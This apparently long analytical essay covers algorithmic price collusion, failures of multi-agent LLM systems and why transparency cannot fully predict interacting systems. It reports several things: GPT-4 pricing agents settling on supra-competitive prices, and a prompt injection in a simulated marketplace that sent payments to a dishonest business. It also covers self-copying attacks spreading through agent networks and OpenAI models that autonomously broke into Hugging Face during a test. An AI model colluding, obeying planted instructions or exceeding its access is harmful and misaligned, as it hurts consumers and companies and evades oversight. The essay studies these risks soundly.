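Language models don't need long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They instructed each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself.

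The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the program should not do anything that undermines profitability. The second stated that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and brought the two firms' total profits close to the monopoly level. The link between lower prices and higher sales was not new information for GPT-4. To a compliance officer, the first version would look like an ordinary business instruction.

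In some of their notes, the models warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from earlier points with a model's notes replaced by such a warning. The model then set substantially higher prices. This shows that the warnings can raise prices, but not how much of the original increase they explain. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war. The models also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much as the Q-learning programs did.

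The high prices also appeared when the researchers added random noise, made demand unequal between the firms, or paired different kinds of pricing program. They appeared again with the newer GPT-5.2, so the effect was not limited to an early model.

In other markets, firms choose how much to produce and the price follows from the total supply. A 2026 experiment in *Institutional AI* had language models run two firms that each made several products. The models could divide the market by specialising in different products. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without special rules. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, but enforced penalties reduced the share to 5.6%. The experiment measured collusion by how specialised and concentrated production became, regardless of whether the models described their actions as cooperation.

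### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from the German petrol stations that began to adopt pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations' profit margins before and after they seemed to adopt it. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported these results for local markets with two stations:

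| Stations using pricing software | Average margin (neither = 100) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| One | 100 |
| Both | 128 |

The interaction formula from the first section gives 128 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 28. Since adoption by one station alone did not change margins, the whole increase comes from both stations using the software. Someone who studied only markets with a single adopter would have concluded that the software was harmless.

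*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's co-authors, gives a later estimate that margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations that had all adopted. Across all markets, adoption raised margins by about 15%, and the effect was much stronger where a station had local competitors. The final version of the study, which Harrington (2024) quotes, again finds that margins in two- and three-station markets rose only if every station adopted.

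No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading. This method may have included stations that changed their behaviour for other reasons and missed adopters whose behaviour changed too little.

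Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect higher margins may be more likely to adopt it. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. They assumed that support from a brand's headquarters influences a station's decision but has little to do with local conditions. If brands mainly promoted the software where margins were about to rise anyway, the estimates would still be too high.

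Where all stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Retaliation could explain this pattern, as could a fixed rule to match lower prices. A one-sided speed advantage does not explain the results well, because it should have raised margins when only one station adopted. Brown and MacKay also read the German results as a sign of collusion or commitment by both sides. The data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same company's software, which could have passed information between them.

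### Slow learning, fragile settings and simple markets

The most obvious obstacle for Q-learning is the time it takes. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls this too slow for learning in a live market, though it also cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their programs as self-learning.

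Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in simulations first. To test how well such training transfers, they gave trained programs new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that could still take months in a shop. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs learn to collude much faster, but only in some runs. Language models weaken the objection further, because they reached high prices within 300 periods with no training in the market.

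The results also depend on settings. A little random pricing removed the effect that Hansen and colleagues found, and a few words in the instructions greatly changed the language models' prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews earlier work in which programs price competitively when they learn what every possible price would have earned, but charge more than the competitive price when they learn only from the price they chose. But *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with simple programs that estimate demand and then charge the price that looks best. Its results do not require synchronised programs or particular settings. A single simulation therefore cannot show how common the problem is, but the problem is not confined to one kind of program.

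*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two sellers. Collusion generally becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. The Q-learning programs' profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a sceptical review, doubts that price signals are enough for sellers to coordinate when their circumstances differ. Yet when one Q-learning seller's costs were half the other's, the profit gain was still 76%. Real markets combine several of these complications, but Calvano and colleagues tested them only one at a time.

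### What competition law covers

Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law whether they use software or not. The law is much harder to apply when two firms buy pricing programs separately and end up charging more. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, American courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, as requiring an agreement reached by communicating. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

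The case is less clear when competitors share a software supplier, because the supplier could coordinate their prices even if they never speak to each other. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, claiming that landlords had used the software to coordinate higher rents. Plaintiffs in another suit made a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. These cases concern alleged coordination through a common supplier, so they do not settle what happens when separate programs arrive at high prices by themselves.

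Fisher (2025) found no consensus on whether existing antitrust law can deal with such autonomous collusion. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was referring to firms that do not understand their own pricing technology, and his warning does not make parallel pricing illegal without an agreement.

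Some economists want the law to apply to pricing rules as well as communication. Authorities could obtain companies' programs and test them in a simulated market, which they cannot do with human managers. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging programs that respond to price cuts in ways designed to keep prices high. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, proposed that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms caught in anti-competitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also suggested considering whether to hold the companies that supply the software liable.

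A ban on retaliation would not cover the correlated experiments or the random pricing policy, because neither involves a threat. It would also not cover cases where only one seller can reprice quickly. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that the law should address harm from pricing algorithms even in markets without collusion. Another option is to check whether each seller could have earned more with different prices, given what its competitors charged. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that such an audit can detect statistical mistakes and learned retaliation, but may fail if the auditor does not know the sellers' costs. In the two-shop example, $8 is the monopoly price because the products cost nothing to supply. If the shops could persuade an auditor that each unit cost them $5.33, $8 would look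 like a competitive price.

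## What new interactions appear when language-model agents deal with one another?

Two pricing programs can affect each other only through prices and sales. An LLM agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, can also write to other agents and act on their replies. It might read a supplier's offer, ask about delivery, look for something cheaper and then pay, in an order its developer never fixed.

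This freedom makes testing harder. The Q-learning programs in the previous section could face only 225 combinations of past prices (15 × 15), so a tester could try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to test.

An agent may also deal with another that works for a stranger. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve different people and keep information private. Some of these failures cannot happen in a team that shares one workspace. For example, an agent might tell a seller the most its owner would pay, which helps the seller at the owner's expense.

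The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues is a small example of agents dealing with each other for the first time. One model had learned American driving rules and the other Indian rules. A version of GPT-4 that can read images turned simulated scenes on a two-lane road into text. Each driving model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane, and the pair failed if their moves blocked an ambulance. The mixed pair failed far more often than the untrained pair.

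Hammond and colleagues report no results for two cars trained on the same country's rules, or for one car alone, so the training may have made each model a worse driver with any partner. The clash of rules is the more likely explanation, because the two models often disagreed about which side to pull over to, but testing a same-rules pair would have shown which explanation is right.

### How one agent's claim becomes another's evidence

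Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each handled by a different agent that gets it right 98% of the time. If every step depends on the one before and the errors are independent, the task succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

The chain's 33% failure rate is serious, but it is not a harmful interaction effect. It is lower than the 40% total of the 20 separate failure rates because a run with two errors still counts as one failure. One agent that did all 20 steps with the same reliability would fail just as often.

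Hammond and colleagues' experiment with repeatedly rewritten news articles fits this pattern. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% after eight rewrites, as one would expect if each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers (0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.585). A wrong answer could mean that a rewrite had changed a fact or merely dropped it, as a version for teenagers might, so the experiment measured lost information in general rather than falsehood alone.

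Agents can become more confident in a claim without new evidence if they mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose a blog post claims that a company will miss a deadline, and the post is strong enough evidence to raise the probability from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A search agent passes on the claim, and a news agent that read the same post repeats it. If a forecasting agent treats the two reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 twice and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. A third report based on the same post would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%, although the evidence still supports only 75%.

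Here the harm does come from the interaction. The search agent and the news agent both accurately reported what they had read, and the forecasting agent would have been right to combine their reports if those had been independent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure among agents that forecast events. The agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This was a single case, so it does not show how common the problem is.

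### Why a checker may miss the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to add a second agent that checks every step. Suppose a checker never rejects correct work and catches 90% of errors, except those it would have made itself. The benefit then depends on how many mistakes it shares with the first agent:

| Checking at each of the 20 steps | Errors left per step | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
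|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2% | 67% |
| One checker that shares none of the first agent's mistakes | 0.2% | 96% |
| One checker that shares half of them | 1.1% | 80% |
| Ten checkers that all share the same half | 1.0% | 82% |

In the third row, the checker misses all of the shared errors (1%) and a tenth of the others (0.1%). Adding nine more checkers with the same blind spots hardly helps, just as adding more traders with correlated errors does not make a market price accurate. Some overlap is likely in practice, since even language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

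A check that does not rely on a language model, such as running the code or looking up the bank balance, is less likely to share the agents' mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checking the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents and the finished result.

Real checkers also reject correct work. In another forecasting case, criticism from the other agents suppressed one agent's correct minority view. Averaging the agents' first answers would have kept some of the information in that view.

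### A marketplace of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which up to 100 customer agents bought from 300 business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

The researchers scored each purchase in dollars. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the dish costs $11 on average. A meal that meets both requirements is worth twice the average price, or $22, and a meal that meets only one is worth nothing. If the agent pays $10 at a restaurant with live music, the customer gains $12. If it pays $10 at one without it, the customer loses $10.

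GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain when the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses. All models did worse when the agents had to conduct a more realistic search themselves, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. The conversations between agents were useful in that the agents could ask about live music and parking, which the rule ignores.

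When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes poor offers more likely to arrive early. In a separate test with three businesses, the agents took the first offer 60–100% of the time and in most cases almost never took the third. If real customers' agents behaved like this, a business would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or lowering its price.

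The cost of this haste to customers is less clear. A companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. If their offers were also identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first, because haste costs the customer money only when a better offer would have arrived later.

Bansal and colleagues compared the market's results with those of simple choice rules, but did not test the same agents alone. Their comparison measures how well the agents did, but not how much of the result came from their interaction. A customer agent might take the first of three offers even if a fixed script, rather than other agents, sent them. Its haste would then be a fault of the individual agent, which its developer could find without a market.

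The simulator also accepts rule-based agents, so researchers could run the missing comparison. They could keep the customer agents, replace the business agents with scripts that send comparable offers, and measure how much the customers' gains change. They would also need to repeat the comparison with newer models, since those in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Messages that carry instructions

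A pricing program treats a competitor's price only as a number, but an LLM agent may treat a sentence in a message as an order, even if the sender has no authority over the agent. Planting such orders in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

Some businesses in the simulated marketplace put prompt injections in their descriptions. One description contained a fake emergency notice claiming that health officials had closed a competitor and that the FBI was investigating the others. Prompt injection often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the customers used GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the manipulation the researchers tried.

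An instruction on a dishonest web page can deceive a single agent. Agents begin to interact when the deceived one passes the instruction on to another. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gu and others in which one manipulated image spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled every round, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million agents (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million), and one more round would reach two million.

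Lee and Tiwari, whom Hammond and colleagues also cite, produced self-copying attacks with text alone. The interaction effect is large in both experiments, because the harm to the network far exceeds what the same image or message could do to one isolated agent. But the researchers planted the attacks themselves. An attack keeps spreading only if each agent it takes over passes it, on average, to more than one new agent, much as a feedback loop needs a gain above one to grow. Whether that happens in practice depends on how often agents exchange messages and how many resist the attack.

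### Why teams of agents fail

Developers often divide a task among agents with different roles, such as programmer and tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of such teams in seven software frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The paper sorted the failures into 14 types, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

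These rates do not show that working as a team caused the failures. If a team fails 60% of its tasks, teamwork helped if a single agent with the same model, tools and budget fails 70% of them, but hurt if that agent fails only 30%. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often do little better than single agents on popular benchmarks, but their main analysis does not include matched single-agent runs. Some of the failure types they identify, such as repeating a completed step, could also affect a single agent.

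Redesigning parts of a team without changing the language model gave better evidence that its organisation matters. One change improved the team's success by 9.4% and another by 15.6%, so at least some of the failures came from how the agents worked together and not from the limits of the model.

The results of testing an agent alone also depend on the choice of test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. Agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what chance would produce. An agent that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another, so researchers who attribute a harm to interaction have to rule out weaknesses that their solo test missed.

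### The case that these are ordinary bugs

Many failures of agent systems have causes outside the agents. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, examined 1,196 failures recorded in public software projects on GitHub. They attributed 47.5% to causes outside the agent, such as a service that was down or had changed its interface. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures, compared with 2.8% of those described in research papers. Planning failures made up only 0.7% on GitHub, compared with 8.1% in the papers.

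Even the failures that Li and colleagues attribute to agents were often mundane, such as calling a tool with the wrong arguments. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of methods for running teams of agents, reports that more than half of one method's errors on two sets of test questions came from incorrectly formatted output, although the researchers had picked this case because it was an outlier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also describes many of the failures it covers as plain unreliability.

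Li and colleagues warn that their percentages do not show how common each failure is in practice. Developers can easily recognise and report a broken connection, but an agent that trusted a weak claim may leave no error message. Many of the projects also used only one agent.

The method also makes interactions hard to see. Before labelling anything, the researchers used a language model to split each report into steps with a single fault. A failure caused by two acceptable behaviours combining would have had no single fault to extract. The researchers had a category for failures in which the agent and its surroundings both played a part, but only ten of the 1,196 cases ended up in it.

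A failure can also be both an ordinary bug and an interaction effect. Suppose one agent writes 4 March as 04/03 and another reads it as 3 April. Each follows its own date convention correctly and would pass its own tests, but together they book the wrong flight. Telephone engineers would call this a feature interaction. But if a booking website is down, a single agent fails just as a team does. The sceptics' case is therefore strong for outages, which are a large part of the GitHub evidence, but weaker for mismatched formats.

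*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the records published by Cemri and colleagues for one familiar type of bug, which can arise when several programs use the same data at the same time, and found none. This puts the likely rate below 0.61%. However, those records mostly cover conversations and tool use, so the bug may be more common where agents constantly edit shared files or databases.

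### What has happened outside the laboratory

There are few documented cases of harm from LLM agents interacting in live settings. Hammond and colleagues mention an episode they call harmless, in which the operators of an online forum added AI bots to improve the discussion. The bots ended up talking among themselves and crowded out the human participants, which could not have happened with only one bot.

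The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, stated that recent incidents had illustrated the challenge of controlling "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The passage does not name the incidents.

The likeliest incident behind the Bank of England's mention of multi-agent dynamics is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models, acting autonomously, had hacked into the company during a test. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* covers an earlier meeting of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which had discussed recent incidents in AI tests, and gives the break-in as a high-profile example. Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot"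 and wrote that agents can "collaborate through unapproved channels", which would explain why the Bank mentioned these dynamics.

It is still an inference that the Bank was referring to the break-in. LBC's article does not attribute the example to the committee, and Fitzgerald notes that a letter on AI risks from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, did not directly address the break-in. The Bank also wrote of "incidents", so it probably meant more than one.

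Unlike a simulated market, the break-in affected a real company, but it is not clear that interaction between agents caused it. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the test in isolation with a single agent that had the same tools and as much time. If that agent also broke in, the main problem would be the individual model's behaviour. LBC's account mentions no such comparison.

The Bank of England's warnings about markets concern events that have not happened. In June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents responding in the same way to similar prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She added that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes similar concerns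 in the November assessment, including about agents that interact across financial institutions.

Breeden's scenario is one of correlated behaviour and does not require agents to exchange messages. The experiments with language-model traders gave mixed results on such behaviour. The Bank is now working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out whether agents can cause herding.

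## If every component were fully transparent, why might the whole still not be understood?

Researchers who study interacting systems often cannot see the programs involved. Suppose every company published the code of its automated decision systems, the weights of its learned models (the numbers that training adjusts) and all the training data. Anyone could then inspect or run any component, but several obstacles to predicting the joint result would remain. More disclosure would remove only some of them.

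### Missing context

The published code of the two car-charging controllers would show that each shifts up to 6 MW to the cheapest hour. It would not show how many customers have plugged in their cars tonight, how much power other households are using, or whether a third company has started charging cars on the same line.

Lenders have the same problem. FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), a research summary from a centre at the University of Zurich, points out that a bank's chance of default depends on every other bank's chance of default in the network. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, calls this a "complex simultaneity problem". A lender can know everything about a borrower and still misjudge the loan, because the borrower may rely on repayments from banks the lender has never dealt with.

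More disclosure can remove much of this obstacle, but analysts need a list of the systems operating in each place and current data on what they are doing, rather than the systems' code. Such data can be sensitive, since a live record of car charging, for example, reveals when people are at home. It also goes out of date quickly. A record of buy orders from the morning of the Flash Crash would have been badly misleading by the afternoon.

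### Too many combinations

Even with a complete list of the systems, there may be too many combinations to check. Thirty systems form 435 pairs and more than a billion groups of two or more. At one second per test, testing every pair would take about seven minutes, and testing every group would take about 34 years.

If each of the 30 systems has ten internal states, such as ten charging levels, they have 10³⁰ joint states. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all.

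The number of states a system can be in multiplies with every component added, which engineers call the state-explosion problem. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) describe it as the main practical obstacle to model checking, in which a program searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule. Even when the search time for a fixed rule grows only in proportion to the number of states, it still multiplies with each added component.

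Publishing more code may reveal that most joint states need no separate check, although their number stays the same. If the 30 systems fall into ten groups of three, and no group can affect another, an analyst has only 10 × 10³ = 10,000 states to check. If all 30 are copies of one program and only the number of copies in each state matters, there are about 212 million cases, which an ordinary computer can search. Algorithmic monoculture can therefore make joint errors easier to analyse, even though it also makes them more likely.

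### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Sometimes a clever method can find the dangerous states without visiting all the others. Suppose ten trading programs sell at fixed intervals of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 minutes, and have all just sold at the same moment. Watching them for a year would not reveal when this will happen again, but multiplying the ten intervals shows that it will take 6,469,693,230 minutes, or about 12,300 years.

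The shortcut works because the programs follow regular cycles. Suppose instead that they read a shared news feed, and each headline moves each program from one internal state to another. The problem is then to determine whether any sequence of headlines could make all of them sell at once. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that this kind of problem is PSPACE-complete, as *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) recounts.

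PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it.

The news-feed problem belongs to the class because a search need not store a map of all the joint states. Someone who guessed the right headlines would have to remember only the current joint state and the number of headlines so far, which takes about 60 digits for 30 programs with ten states each. A search that does not rely on guesses needs only roughly the square of that amount of memory.

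The problem is as hard as any in the class because small machines can together act as a computer. Each memory cell can be a machine whose state is the symbol it holds, and another machine can keep track of the next instruction. Asking whether these machines can ever reach a bad state then amounts to asking whether a computer program will ever print a certain word. In Kozen's version, the feed lists the steps of a computation, and each machine checks one small part of that record without exchanging messages with the others.

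A fast method that worked for every group of communicating machines would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

When the number of joint states is finite, an answer is always possible, though it may be slow. As *Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* explains, a computer can in principle map all the joint states and search the map. If unread messages can pile up without limit, the number of joint states is infinite, and no program can answer the question in every case. More disclosure does not help in either case, because the analyst in these problems already knows every rule.

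### Banks that bet on one another's failure

The whole can be hard to understand even when the parts are simple. Suppose a shock leaves some banks unable to pay their debts in full, and a regulator knows every bank's contracts and cash. A bank's recovery rate is the share of its debts that it can pay. To clear the network, the regulator must find recovery rates that are consistent with one another, because the money one bank pays is part of what another has available to pay its own debts.

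This is easy with ordinary debts. The regulator can assume that every bank pays in full, work out which ones cannot, lower their rates and repeat. The rates settle because they can only fall.

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract in which the seller pays the buyer if a third bank defaults. The less that bank can repay, the more the seller pays. An example in *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023) includes two banks that have each sold a CDS on the other. Suppose each has 75 in cash, owes 100, and must pay up to another 100 if the other bank defaults. Without the swaps, each could pay 75% of its debts. With the swaps, each bank's shortfall increases the other's debts, and both end up owing 150 and paying 50%.

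That network is still easy to clear, because the two banks do well or badly together. Clearing becomes harder with "naked" swaps, whose buyers have not lent to the third bank and so gain from its default. Suppose banks X, Y and Z each owe 100, and each owns only a naked swap for 100: X's is on Y, Y's is on Z and Z's is on X. A large, solvent bank sold all three swaps. If X, Y and Z all pay in full, the swaps pay nothing, so none of the three can pay anything. If none of them pays, every swap pays 100, so all three can pay in full. The regulator's calculation alternates between these two results forever, although a consistent answer exists, in which each bank pays half of what it owes.

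If X and Y are the only banks and each holds a naked swap on the other, any two recovery rates that add up to 100% are consistent. X may pay everything it owes and Y nothing, or the reverse. Even with complete information and unlimited computing power, the regulator could not determine which bank fails.

*The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) showed that small groups of banks linked by these swaps can add, subtract and compare numbers, so a network of banks can behave like an electronic circuit with loops. It also proved that finding even approximately consistent recovery rates is PPAD-complete when defaults involve no extra costs.

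PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. These problems are often pictured as a huge maze of one-way corridors without junctions. Anyone who enters at the start of a corridor must eventually reach an end, but the corridor may be extremely long. A fast method for clearing every network with swaps would also give a fast method for every other problem in PPAD. One of these is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

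Working out only which banks default, without exact recovery rates, is just as hard. The problem is still hard if a central bank guarantees every payment under the contracts. In the hard networks that Schuldenzucker and colleagues built, a chart of who owes money to whom would look simple because it has no loops. Loops appear only when the chart also includes the banks on whose default each swap depends.

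Accepting a rough answer makes the problem easier only if the permitted error is large. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if each bank's rate may differ by up to about 25 percentage points from what the other rates imply. A fast method exists above about 28 points, and at 50 points the task is trivial because the regulator can enter 50% for every bank whose solvency is in doubt.

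### Small errors that grow

Some systems are easy to compute but hard to predict. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example from chaos theory, turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. Here are two sequences whose starting points differ by one in a million:

| Step | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
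| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

An error in measuring the starting point roughly doubles at each step on average, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. The rule is simple enough to fit on one line, but publishing it does not reduce the error. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays the problem by only about ten steps. In some other systems, such as feedback loops that meet the small-gain condition, errors shrink.

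Errors can also grow across a network of contracts. Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues found in *The price of complexity in financial networks* (2016) that estimates of systemic risk become less accurate as the network becomes more complex. Battiston's slides, *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (2020), include formulas for three banks connected in different ways.

For example, suppose a bank's outside investments can gain or lose up to 1⅔ times its capital, with every result in that range equally likely. The bank then has a 20% chance of failing by itself. If it has also lent 3⅓ times its capital to banks that fail and repay only 70%, the loss uses up all its capital, and its chance of failing rises to 50%. If they repay 60%, the chance is 60%. The formulas then give these probabilities that all three banks fail:

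| Network | If failed banks repay 70% | If failed banks repay 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one bank lends to the other two | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Chain: one lends to the next, which lends to the third | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Ring: each lends to the next | 12.5% | 21.6% |

If 60% is mistaken for 70%, the true risk is therefore a fifth higher than the estimate in the star, but nearly three-quarters higher in the ring. The ring's figures are pessimistic because they include cases in which the three banks' failures would sustain one another, even though nothing would have caused any bank to fail first.

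Publishing every contract would correct mistakes about who has lent to whom, and those mistakes can also distort the estimate badly. It would not reveal the repayment rate, because that depends on what a failed bank's assets later sell for. Battiston notes that the legal process can take months or years.

### When publication changes the outcome

People and programs may respond to what others disclose. Suppose a grid operator correctly predicts that the two charging companies will draw 12 MW from the 10 MW line at 2 a.m., and publishes the forecast. Both companies move their charging to 3 a.m. to avoid the overload, and the line is overloaded then instead. A forecast of 6 MW in each hour could come true, but only if the companies agree which one moves.

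People may exploit what they learn from published code. Sarao profited from traders' predictable responses to large sell orders without seeing anyone's code, and published code would make such responses easier to find. Publishing a price-matching program could also help keep prices high, because competitors could verify that it will match their prices.

People react to secrecy as well as to disclosure. FINEXUS argues that when the cost of a financial collapse is very uncertain, cautious regulators are more likely to rescue banks, and that banks take more risk because they expect this. Disclosure therefore changes what people react to, sometimes for the better, but it cannot stop them from reacting.

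### Hard in the worst case, easier in practice

The hardness results imply only that no fast method works in every case, if the usual beliefs about these classes are right. Real networks may be much easier than the ones researchers build for proofs.

Without naked swaps, for instance, the simple method of starting from full payment and lowering the rates works again. Schuldenzucker and colleagues show that the number of steps it needs is at most the number of banks divided by the permitted error. For 144 banks, the number in one European Central Bank framework, and an error of one percentage point, the maximum is 14,400 steps.

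Networks with naked swaps may be manageable too. Schuldenzucker and colleagues suggest looking for fast methods for networks where only a few banks are the subject of swaps, or where few swaps are naked. They also cite earlier work that used general-purpose optimisation software effectively. In one restricted type of network that Čertík studied, clearing is easy if each bank holds at most one swap, but can be PPAD-complete if banks hold two.

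Whether real networks are easy to analyse is an empirical question. Having few naked swaps would help, but Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite a New York insurance regulator's estimate that 80% of swaps were speculative. That estimate dates from around the 2008 financial crisis, and later reforms may have reduced the share. A network that is easy to analyse on a calm day may also become harder to analyse in a crisis, and an attacker may look for the unusual cases that an analyst's method handles badly.

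Averages can also be predictable when individual paths are not. For almost any starting point, the sequence produced by 4x(1 − x) spends about 20% of its steps above 0.9, but nobody can predict from a rough measurement of the starting point whether step 50 will be one of them. Such an average may be enough for an insurer who needs to know how often a line will overload over ten years, but the operator who has to keep the line working tonight needs the path. Averages can also hide the rare day when many systems act together.

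### Checking the parts against promises

Engineers can avoid searching all the joint states by giving each component an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees something about the component's behaviour as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. An analyst checks each component against its own contract, then checks that the guarantees together make all the assumptions true.

Suppose 30 controllers share the 10 MW line, nobody else uses it, and each controller guarantees to draw at most a third of a megawatt. If each controller has ten states, the analyst checks 300 states and adds up 30 limits, instead of searching 10³⁰ joint states. The companies don't have to publish their code for these checks if they let a trusted inspector see it.

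Contracts that depend on each other need careful wording. Suppose two controllers can each stay within 5 MW only if the voltage is steady, which requires the other to stay within 5 MW too. Each contract might require its controller to stay within 5 MW in any minute when the other does. If both then draw 6 MW, they overload the line by 2 MW, but neither breaches its contract, because each limit applies only when the other controller stays within 5 MW.

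A small change fixes this. Each controller is now guaranteed to stay within 5 MW in the next minute if the other has done so in every minute so far. If both start within the limit, both will stay within it in the second minute, then in the third, and so on. Neither can be the first to exceed the limit, so the condition on each guarantee is always met.

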